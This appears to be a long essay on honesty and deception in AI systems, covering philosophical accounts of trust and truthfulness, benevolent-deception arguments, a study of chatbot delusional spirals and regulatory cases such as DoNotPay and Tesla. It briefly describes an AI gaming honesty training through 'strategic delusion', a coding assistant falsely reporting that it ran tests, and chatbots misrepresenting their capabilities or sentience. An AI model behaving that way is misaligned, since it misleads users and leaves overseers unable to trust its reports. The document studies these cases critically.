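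Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use this distinction to explain why they restrict honesty to systems that people can appropriately treat as persons. Betrayal and gratitude are fitting responses to a person, but it makes no sense to feel betrayed by an alarm clock. Nejati-Mehr's group defines honesty through trust, so it can't apply where only reliance makes sense. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate probabilities without acting as an agent, and they want it to be honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that a system without agency can be neither honest nor dishonest. They argue that its safety should rest on its reliability, like a calculator's, which implies that a tool needs only to be reliable.

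It is unclear how many AI systems this covers. Anthropic's published constitution for its assistant Claude often discusses Claude as if it were a person, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could be one. A company that gives its assistant a first name and has it say "I promise" also invites trust, so it can't reasonably answer complaints by comparing the assistant to an alarm clock, which makes no promises.

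### Trustworthy machines

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that machines can deserve trust as well as reliance. They argue that Baier's account is too centred on humans, since a self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy without having goodwill. They also reject an adaptation of Hawley's account in which a machine's design commits it to certain tasks. A cancer program designed so badly that it couldn't recognise the simplest tumours would still keep all its commitments, because it would do everything its design required, yet it would clearly be less trustworthy than one that could recognise them.

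In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, so there is a fact about what a heart ought to do. Artefacts can similarly acquire functions from their design or from a history of success. People can therefore expect a cancer-detection program to find tumours as they expect a babysitter to turn up, because it ought to, and not merely predict that it will, as they predict rain. Kelp and Simion accept that, on this view, a machine may be able to betray someone.

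Critics have tested the account on YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that their account implies only that the system would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching. The answer is consistent, but it means that calling a system trustworthy tells a user little unless someone specifies what it is trustworthy for. Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) instead keeps the goodwill account and requires the technology to be reliable and the people involved to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that well-meaning people with reliable equipment can still run a system that treats some groups unjustly.

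Their account also differs from the results view by requiring a trustworthy AI system to be disposed to do its job "in the way" that its makers designed or selected it to. A program that found every tumour by some unintended route might therefore not count as trustworthy. But training selects whatever works, so the hospital program that looked for red borders was working as training had shaped it, though not as anyone intended. The account seems to need a way to choose between the designer's intention and the training history when they conflict.

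### Judging statements by their truth

The view that dependable results are enough needs a standard for judging an assistant's statements, since these are among its results. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose judging an AI system's statements by whether they are true, regardless of what the system believes. In their terms, an honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful one states only, or almost only, what is true. If an assistant says a dangerous drug is safe because it believes so, the statement is honest but not truthful.

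One reason they give for preferring truth is that it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, so a developer who wanted to escape an honesty rule could build a system whose beliefs nobody could identify. Another is that a system might have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. Such a system could mislead people without any part of it saying what it did not believe.

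A further problem has been called "strategic delusion". An AI sales assistant might be rewarded in training both for telling customers that a mattress cures back pain and for saying only what it believes. It could earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim, and would then pass any test of honesty while misleading every customer. It would still fail a standard of truth, because the claim is false whatever the assistant believes.

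No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues would penalise only negligent ones. A falsehood is negligent if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgment depends on the information the system had, what current AI can do, and the standards of the subject, not on why the system made the statement. The standard can become stricter as AI improves. It also covers tone to some extent, since a probably true statement may still be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

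Under this version of the results view, an assistant may say nothing about how it reached an answer, but anything it does say about its method must be true. If a coding assistant reports that it ran the tests when it didn't, the report is false even if the code works. Displayed reasoning is a harder case, because it is unclear whether showing a series of steps amounts to stating that they produced the answer.

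Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that both problems come from defining honesty too narrowly. They describe a detective, Cooper, who can't lie but needs to pass a lie detector at a flat-earth society. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. Everything he tells the society is sincere, but he is carrying out a dishonest plan to deceive it. An agent that was honest in its longer plans as well as its individual statements would never take the pill. Their definition also counts a negligent falsehood as dishonest, because it gives the listener a reason to distrust the speaker.

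Evans and colleagues add that a system could meet the standard of truth and still mislead people, as Athanasius misled his persecutors. They would like systems to avoid this too, but consider that requirement too vague for a first standard. They suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would call its statement misleading, but this helps only people who think to ask.

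The richer idea of honesty is probably a better goal for someone training an assistant, but it is less useful to a regulator, who would have to find out whether the system had, in effect, taken the pill. Cooper decided to deceive himself, whereas the mattress assistant might acquire its belief through training without anyone, including the assistant, deciding anything. The regulator would then have no plan to find, even though customers would be just as badly informed.

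### A proof that anyone can check

Mathematics has the best examples of results that stand regardless of how someone found them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that month. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full, and is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

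A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Two independent tools had first confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

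None of these checks required knowing how Claude found the argument, and the proof would be just as good if Claude had guessed every line.

People still have to check that the computer has proved what they think it has. Xena, a mathematics blog, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have assumed so.

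The certificate also covers only this proof, so someone has to check Claude's next one too. That is practical in mathematics because a computer can do most of the checking. Some everyday answers are also easy to check. The tenant facing eviction, for example, could phone the court. But many predictions can't be checked until it is too late to act on them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. On one set of records, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a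 randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

Another model was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But a hospital that followed the rule might send these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

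Accuracy on the records could not reveal the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients died after intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. A model that predicted these rates would be right about both groups. If the hospital then sent the asthma patients home, 20% might die. Testing the model on another 100,000 old records would only confirm the 5% figure, because nearly all the asthma patients in them would have had intensive care too.

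The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see which number was responsible and change it.

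Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.858, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Using a readable model therefore did not reduce accuracy in this case, though each patient's record had only 46 entries, and a language model is much harder to read.

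A supporter of the results view can say that the neural networks never had a good record at the intended job. The patient data showed who died under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die at home. Similarly, Caruana (2022) says in a later talk that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who aren't using it to choose treatments. This defence is correct, but to get a record at the intended job, doctors would have had to send asthma patients home and count the deaths. Reading the rule exposed the problem before anyone was hurt.

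### What a track record must include

A track record can substitute for knowing how a system reaches its answers only if it comes from the job the system will do, including the effects of people acting on those answers. For the pneumonia model, the record should include what happened to patients after doctors followed its advice. It also needs cases in which the usual cues are missing or misleading, like the urgent letters on plain paper. Someone other than the system, and preferably other than its developer, should decide which answers were right.

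A system's track record should give separate figures for different groups, since a model could be right about 97% of patients and still be wrong about nearly everyone with asthma. The record must also come from the version in use, because an update can change how a system works without changing its name or voice.

Rare but serious errors are the hardest to rule out by checking results alone. If a system has handled 300 independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester would need about 30,000 cases without a failure, all similar to the ones it will handle in use. When testers can't collect that many, or when each failure could kill someone, they can hardly do without some knowledge of how the system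 works. Calculators are less of an exception than they seem, because the engineers who designed them know how they add, even though the accountants who use them may not.

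## The view that some false impressions are acceptable

On the results view, a false impression of an AI system does no harm if people still expect the right results. Some philosophers and designers go further and accept false impressions that do change what people expect. They argue that such impressions can be useful, and that people sometimes agree to them, as when they buy a ticket to a magic show.

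### Stage magic

In 1993 Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who worked for Apple, recommended that interface designers use the techniques of stage magicians, who do one thing while the audience sees another. He thought these techniques were honest as long as the illusion was limited to the performance. A magician can play a character with supernatural powers if he doesn't claim to have them after the show. A computer can likewise present a warm, intelligent character if its users know that it is a machine.

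The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, takes up this comparison but thinks it makes the audience too passive. A performance needs spectators, and someone who chats with a companion robot helps to create the story of their companionship. He would therefore ask whether the performance is good for the people in it, rather than whether the companionship is real. The answer can vary. People might want robots to mow lawns but not to act as friends, or might accept robot friends for adults but not for young children. Designers and users share responsibility for the result.

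The ethicists Robert and Linda Sparrow disagree, holding that failing to see the world accurately is itself a minor moral failure, and that people are no better off for believing that someone cares about them if nobody does. Coeckelbergh has some sympathy for this view but thinks the Sparrows judge the relationship from too detached a position.

Coeckelbergh also says that a robot's capacities depend on how people experience its performance. This is perhaps defensible for feelings, but much less so for practical abilities. Suppose a companion robot seems so attentive that its owner expects it to call for help if she falls. Her experience of the robot doesn't affect whether it can detect a fall. Coeckelbergh could still criticise this robot, because he judges performances partly by their consequences. But to predict those consequences, a designer has to know what the owner wrongly believes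 about the robot, and so still has to ask whether her impression is accurate.

### Well-meant lies

The computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac argue that robots will need to be able to deceive. In their account, ordinary speech follows standing norms, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. These norms can conflict, so a speaker has to rank them. Bridewell and Isaac say in *Reasoning About Deceit* that deception occurs when an ulterior motive outranks the norms, as when a car salesman cares more about the sale than the truth. He can deceive a customer with true statements, for example by praising the wheels to keep the customer from asking about the engine.

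Ulterior motives can also be good. Isaac told Gizmodo in 2017 that if a murderer asked where his intended victim was, a robot that couldn't lie could at best stay silent, while one that could lie might send him the wrong way. Isaac also defended compliments on a colleague's haircut, which, sincere or not, help people feel that they belong to the same group.

Neither of these lies is about what the robot can do. The case for lying about ability is weaker, as one of Bridewell and Isaac's own examples suggests. Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair loyally says he's the best. The compliment is kind, but Will relies on it and auditions for *American Idol*, where the judges laugh until they cry. People also seem to distinguish between these kinds of lies when a robot tells them. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), participants accepted a robot's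 lie that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities.

Understating an ability might be easier to defend. Bridewell describes the "Scotty Principle", named after the engineer in *Star Trek*, which is to multiply the expected time for a job by three. This makes the engineer look brilliant, but it also keeps a supervisor from making plans that a small delay would ruin. An assistant could promise a report in three hours when it usually needs one. But it could protect the user just as well by saying that the report usually takes an hour and that the user should allow three, so the false impression would only improve the assistant's reputation for speed.

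The designer Dieter Rams held that good design is honest and doesn't lead people to expect more than a product can do, according to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* But Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* that researchers have concentrated on malicious deception and ignored deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer.

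Suppose a messaging app marks a photograph as sent as soon as the user taps the button, although the upload takes another four seconds. Magicians similarly do the real work after the audience assumes it is over. The user can put her phone away sooner, and she would hardly mind if she learned about the delay. But if the connection drops and the app still shows "sent", she may wrongly believe that her sister has received a photograph of a hospital letter. The false impression is harmless only if the upload soon finishes or the app soon reports that it failed.

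### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a draft for an April workshop, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) try to set out how much justification a humanlike design needs. They sort systems into levels by which of three traits the systems present themselves as having. Humanlikeness means features that resemble a person's, such as a face or speech. Agency means acting independently towards goals. Selfhood adds a lasting identity and mental states of its own, such as emotions. Each level includes the traits of the level below.

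| Level | What the system claims | Example | Justification required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | None, though some owners will still give it a name |
| 1 | Humanlikeness | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Little, since this should be the standard for most uses |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | A strong reason not to correct the user, such as better learning or health |
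| 3 | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I will miss you if you die" | Absolute necessity, as when someone's life is at risk |

The levels concern what a system claims, not what people infer from it. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes straight from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and can't really love things.

A reading tutor for seven-year-olds might tell them, "I learn so much when you read to me!" Babel and colleagues put this at Level 2. To justify it, the developer should be able to show that children learn more from this tutor than from one that says, "I'm a computer program, and I'm listening for the words you find hard." Someone also has to decide when to tell the children the truth, which Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI" problem. If the tutor keeps no record of what it hears, it learns nothing, so the sentence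 is also a false claim about an ability.

A companion robot that greets a widower with "I missed you" belongs at Level 3, along with Replika, a companion chatbot that tells users it loves and misses them. Relieving loneliness is not a matter of life and death, as talking someone out of suicide is, and Babel and colleagues call it debatable whether this benefit could outweigh the risk of attachment and addiction. The robot could move down the scale by saying that it is only a machine but has noticed he was out all morning. However, they cite doubts about whether a system that keeps admitting it is a machine would still work as a companion.

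The line between the upper levels is unclear. A system at Level 3 represents itself as having beliefs, yet "I believe in you!" is an example of Level 2. A larger limitation is that a system's level indicates little about its reliability. The reading tutor might miss half the words that a child misreads, so her teacher would think she reads much better than she does. A tutor at Level 1 could make the same mistakes, and evidence that children enjoy a friendly voice would not excuse them.

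### Fictions that people know about

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to play the doctor on a whaling ship. The doctor says he has been at sea for thirty years and can set a broken leg in a storm. Neither claim is true of the assistant, but she asked for the story and knows it is fiction. Now suppose a man uses a health app in which an AI called "Dr Ellis" mentions thirty years in practice. He thinks a doctor is typing and cancels an appointment because of what Dr Ellis tells him. The two characters make nearly the same claim, but the man would object if he learned the truth, which the woman already knows.

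Asking whether someone would object is a useful but imperfect test. A person who has grown attached to a companion may forgive a deception they would have refused at the start. Designers also have to predict whether users would object, perhaps by telling some test users the truth and recording how they react.

Babel and colleagues want consent before any of this begins, at every level of their scale. They propose a dialogue in which the system uses example scenarios to explain who is involved, their goals, which methods it may use and what could go wrong. The fiction can still work after this explanation, because people often respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is, as in the experiment with the wax figure. An exercise coach's "I believe in you!" may therefore still encourage someone who has agreed to hear it and knows there is no belief behind it.

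Fictions about ability work differently, because they affect people mostly through what those people believe. A companion robot that can't detect falls might pretend to watch over its owner. If she knows it can't detect them, the pretence won't change her plans. If she doesn't know, the pretence may stop her from buying an alarm, but then she hasn't agreed to it.

She could agree in general terms that the robot may sometimes exaggerate, but then she wouldn't know which of its claims to discount. If it lists ten things it can monitor and one is invented, she can't safely rely on any of them, so her consent would make its true statements less useful too.

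Informed consent to a fiction about ability therefore seems possible only if the person knows roughly what is false and doesn't need to rely on it. A beginner who chooses the easy setting on a chess program meets both conditions, since she knows the program is playing below its full strength and still enjoys winning. If the program lost on purpose without her knowledge, she might enter a tournament and do badly, as Will did at *American Idol*.

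### Robot seals in dementia care

All of this assumes that people can keep track of what they agreed to. Bridewell makes a similar assumption when he says that nobody has to believe what a robot tells them, because people weigh information by its source and context. Some people can't do this, and the British rule on deceptive design singles out vulnerable users for protection.

Paro is a therapy robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to touch. Suppose two women with dementia stroke it. One calls it a clever toy, while the other thinks it is alive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's strict standard, under which a robot's design deceives only if it misleads people into believing the robot is a real human or animal. By that standard, the seal may deceive the second woman but not the first, even if both are equally calm.

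Supporters of the seal, Paro, can say that the woman loses very little. In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, Coeckelbergh denies that deception in care is always unacceptable. Even the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who criticises machines that perform emotion, recognises that Paro has social benefits. The woman also asks almost nothing of the seal, so a false belief about its abilities is unlikely to put her in danger.

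But she can't give informed consent. Babel and colleagues would let a guardian consent for her, but a daughter who agrees is not the one who will be misled, and she may be glad of a reason to visit less. It would be better to know what the mother said early in her illness, since some people would want the seal and others would find the idea humiliating. Her behaviour now matters too. If she worries that the seal won't eat, she is not getting the intended benefit.

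The people around the resident need an accurate picture of the seal even if she doesn't. If nurses assume that the seal gives her enough company, she could lose human contact, whatever she believes about it herself.

### Delusional conversations

Chatbots can sustain much more elaborate fictions than a robot seal can. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had drawn them into delusions. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

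The researchers found participants through a support organisation and a survey for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of message and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score every message against the relevant definitions. One kind was a chatbot misrepresenting its own capabilities, for example by claiming access to private data or promising to keep information secret when it could not.

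Gemini flagged 83,342 chatbot messages of this kind, and all 19 participants had received at least five. One participant had supplied nearly a third of all the messages, so the team also calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the rates, which gave 36.7%. The same average for messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient was 21.2%.

The figure for capabilities is probably much too high. The researchers checked 20 messages for each definition, and human raters confirmed only 5 of the 14 that Gemini had flagged for misrepresenting capabilities. If the same share held across all flagged messages, the rate would fall to about 13%, though 14 messages are too few for a good estimate. The raters also disagreed with one another, and the researchers thought they had wrongly rejected at least one message. The sentience figure is more reliable, since raters confirmed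 13 of 14.

Conversations tended to go on longer after either kind of message. The claims may have kept people talking, or may have been more common in conversations that were already absorbing. The study can't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary users, or whether such claims cause delusions, because Moore and colleagues chose people who reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group. Ordinary users might receive just as many false claims about capabilities and ignore them.

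The study is stronger evidence that people can come to believe something they knew was fiction. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another started out asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character that the chatbot was playing. The audience of Tognazzini's magician goes home after the show, but one of these conversations ran to 5,067 messages. Coeckelbergh's idea of shared responsibility is also hard to apply here because, although several participants helped write the story, they were losing the ability to tell that it was fiction.

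Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. They also think limiting false claims about capabilities could reduce the risk. A strict version of these limits would restrict role play for people who never forget that it is role play, and a sample that includes no such people can't be used to estimate how many there are. A narrower rule would let a chatbot playing a ship's doctor stay in character until the user asks whether to stop taking her real tablets. But the assistant would have to notice that the question was no longer part of the role play, and Moore and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

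## The view that makers and sellers owe the accuracy

On a fourth view, the people who make and sell an AI system owe its users an accurate account of what it can do, and should answer for any false impression it gives. If a chatbot wrongly claims it can keep a secret, the company that sells it can compensate the person who believed the claim, which the chatbot can't do.

The reasons for placing the duty on makers and sellers are mostly practical. The seller of the reception robot with painted eyes chose the eyes, knew there was no camera behind them, and was paid for the robot, while a visitor to the building knew none of this. The maker of a cancer-detection program can test it on 30,000 scans, but a patient has one scan and usually no way to tell whether the program read it correctly. Fines and lawsuits also influence companies but not robots. And a court can hold a company to the expectations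 it created without first deciding whether an AI system can lie.

### Robots as products

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, describes the British rules on robots, which she helped to write. The government wanted to calm people's fears because it worried that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics added two points of their own: robots are not responsible parties under the law, and nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. They agreed unanimously that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots. If people readily treat a robot as a person, a company or government can shift the blame for its own decisions onto the robot. Bryson therefore wants robot makers to have exactly as much responsibility for their products as makers of cars or power tools have for theirs.

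The fifth British rule is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Bryson compares this to using the number plate to trace the owner of an empty car that has smashed into one's house. Boden and colleagues note that Britain registers the keepers of cars but not the owners of dogs, and think robots should be treated like cars. They suggest a searchable online licence that names the maker and the responsible owner. Makers and owners could still share liability, for example if an owner had modified a badly designed robot.

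Bryson also answers designers who say that a companion robot has to deceive lonely people to help them. She treats this as a question for experiments. Someone would first have to show that people can't become attached to a robot without deception, which she thinks unlikely, given how attached they become to fictional characters. The rule also doesn't require makers to play down what they have built, so someone who made a machine quite unlike ordinary ones could satisfy it by telling users about the difference.

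### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under this law, a seller needs evidence for a factual claim about a product before making it. Suppose a company advertises that its program finds errors in leases as well as a lawyer does, but has never tested it. Even if a university later tests the program and finds that the claim was true, the company still broke the rule because it had no evidence when it made the claim.

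The FTC also considers the impression a whole advertisement leaves on reasonable customers, so a seller can mislead them with a name, a picture, or an omission. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, so even a seller as sincere as von Osten could break the law.

The FTC applied these rules to DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and at times charged $36 every two months. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2025, includes these allegations:

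| What DoNotPay advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| An AI lawyer that fits documents to a subscriber's case | Nobody had trained the technology on a full, current set of laws and rulings |
| Expert help with suing someone for assault | The chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and produced a half-page letter |
| A check of a business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only an email address | The tool did no such check |
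| Defamation letters, leases and other documents as part of membership | Some of these features were at times unavailable |
| Praise from the *Los Angeles Times* | A high-school student wrote it for a site that publishes young people's own work |

The FTC's main charge concerned DoNotPay's claim that its service worked like a human lawyer, applying the law to a subscriber's facts and using legal knowledge to avoid mistakes. That claim describes the service's method and abilities as well as its results. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of its legal features, and that the company had neither employed nor hired lawyers to do so. The FTC could therefore bring the charge without proving that the letters were bad, although subscribers had complained that some were unfit for use. DoNotPay could have run a simple test by mixing a few hundred of its letters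 with letters written by lawyers and paying other lawyers to mark them all.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may say or imply that a product performs like a lawyer or another professional only if it already has reliable evidence. This evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The company must also keep any tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims.

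One commenter wanted DoNotPay to add disclaimers and explain how its AI worked, but the FTC (2025) left the order unchanged. DoNotPay can therefore keep its methods private as long as it makes no claims about them, much as the results view would allow. The order binds only DoNotPay, but other companies can learn what the FTC expects from it.

### Titles that require a licence

Calling a product a lawyer also raises a licensing problem, because only people with a licence may practise law. According to the FTC's complaint, the State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In June 2023, the State Bar sent a notice alleging that the service amounted to practising law without a licence. DoNotPay replied that it had removed the phrase from its website and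 social media. The FTC found the phrase in two app stores that November.

California has since banned titles and phrases that imply health advice from an AI system comes from a licensed professional. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers how the system functions as well as how a company advertises it. State licensing boards can enforce it against both developers and the businesses that deploy the system. "Dr Ellis", the AI in the health app that mentioned thirty years in practice, would probably break this law even if the company's advertisements never mentioned a doctor.

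Private lawsuits have raised the same issue. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide, alleging among other things that one of its chatbots had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla began selling driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016. Drivers using either must stay alert and ready to take over. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative law judge's findings and decided that both names were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had also written on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in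 the driver's seat".

The judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which quotes the decision. The judge didn't find the same of "Autopilot", because its meaning is less definite, but found that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car doesn't need the driver's constant attention. Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. It also argued that the sentence on its website described a future aim, but the judge pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense.

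The Tesla case helps answer the worry that signals have no fixed meaning. The judge could use surveys of what people expected the cars to do after seeing Tesla's marketing, without settling what "autopilot" means to a pilot. KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* reported Tesla's later objection that no customer had come forward with a problem. Regulators can act without a customer complaint, and there is good reason to let them, since a driver who wrongly trusts a car may not discover the mistake until a crash. But the judge declined to order compensation, partly because nobody had measured the customers' losses.

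The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. The DMV said in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided any suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which keeps the words the judge called false and adds one that contradicts them. Tesla has sued to overturn the decision and, according to ArcaMax, wants to use both original names again.

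In Europe, where Tesla is still seeking approval in several countries, it has gone further and now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla seems to have changed the names faster under the threat of losing sales than it did under years of criticism.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. Nine years passed between the launch of "Full Self-Driving" and the decision against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla used the delay in its defence, arguing that the DMV had known about both names from the start and had implicitly approved them. Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. Software can change completely in nine years, so a regulator this slow may rule on a product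 that no longer exists.

### Demonstrations with a hidden operator

A company can also make a claim about a robot's abilities by showing it at work. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. He soon added that it could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event while people remotely controlled some of what they did. When one guest asked, the voice coming from a robot replied that a human was assisting it.

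The video accurately showed that the robot's hands could fold a shirt. A buyer, however, would be paying for a robot that could do this with nobody at the controls, and this one couldn't. Musk's correction helped people who read it, but anyone who saw only the video could easily have thought the robot was working on its own.

In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar issue, in a case about a television advertisement in which a shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it at once. The "sandpaper" was sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The court held that presenting an undisclosed mock-up as proof was deceptive even if the cream could do what the company claimed. By the same reasoning, a company that shows a remotely controlled robot as proof of autonomy could be deceiving buyers even if the robot can do the task alone on other days. No court seems to have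 applied this reasoning to robots yet.

The robotics company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. It told customers that a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Buyers also need to know this for their privacy, because the operator can see into their homes.

### What suppliers must tell buyers in the European Union

Advertising law mostly punishes false claims. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to disclose information about them. Under Article 13, a supplier must give the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover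 the system's performance for particular groups of people.

A useful track record needs much the same details. If the makers of the hospital program that sorted letters by their red borders had been honest about its testing, they would have stated in the instructions that all the test letters came from one clinic. That might have prompted the hospital to try letters from the second clinic first. But the makers couldn't have warned anyone about the borders, because they hadn't noticed them.

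An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the instructions go to the deployer. An employer may learn that a screening program is less accurate for older applicants, while a rejected applicant of sixty receives only a rejection email. A separate article requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but people learn very little from this about what the system can do.

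### Claims that no seller has reviewed

DoNotPay's slogan and Tesla's product names were the same for every customer, and someone at each company approved them. A general-purpose assistant makes new claims about itself in each conversation. Suppose an assistant tells a man that it will email him if his flight is delayed, though it can't send email or track flights. Nobody at the company that makes the assistant wrote or approved that promise, and the next customer may get a different one.

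In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The false statement was about fares, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot's claims about itself.

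It does change what a company can reasonably do in advance. The company can't check every sentence, but it can measure how often its assistant goes wrong. If the assistant has two million conversations a day, and reviewers find a false claim of ability in 10 of 5,000 sampled conversations, it is probably misleading people in about 4,000 conversations a day. The company could then train the assistant to stop making such claims, as some companies' published rules for their models already require, or build the missing feature. A regulator could ask to see the figures. This would be more like a product inspection than a review of advertising, and it seems the best way to extend the seller's duty to assistants.

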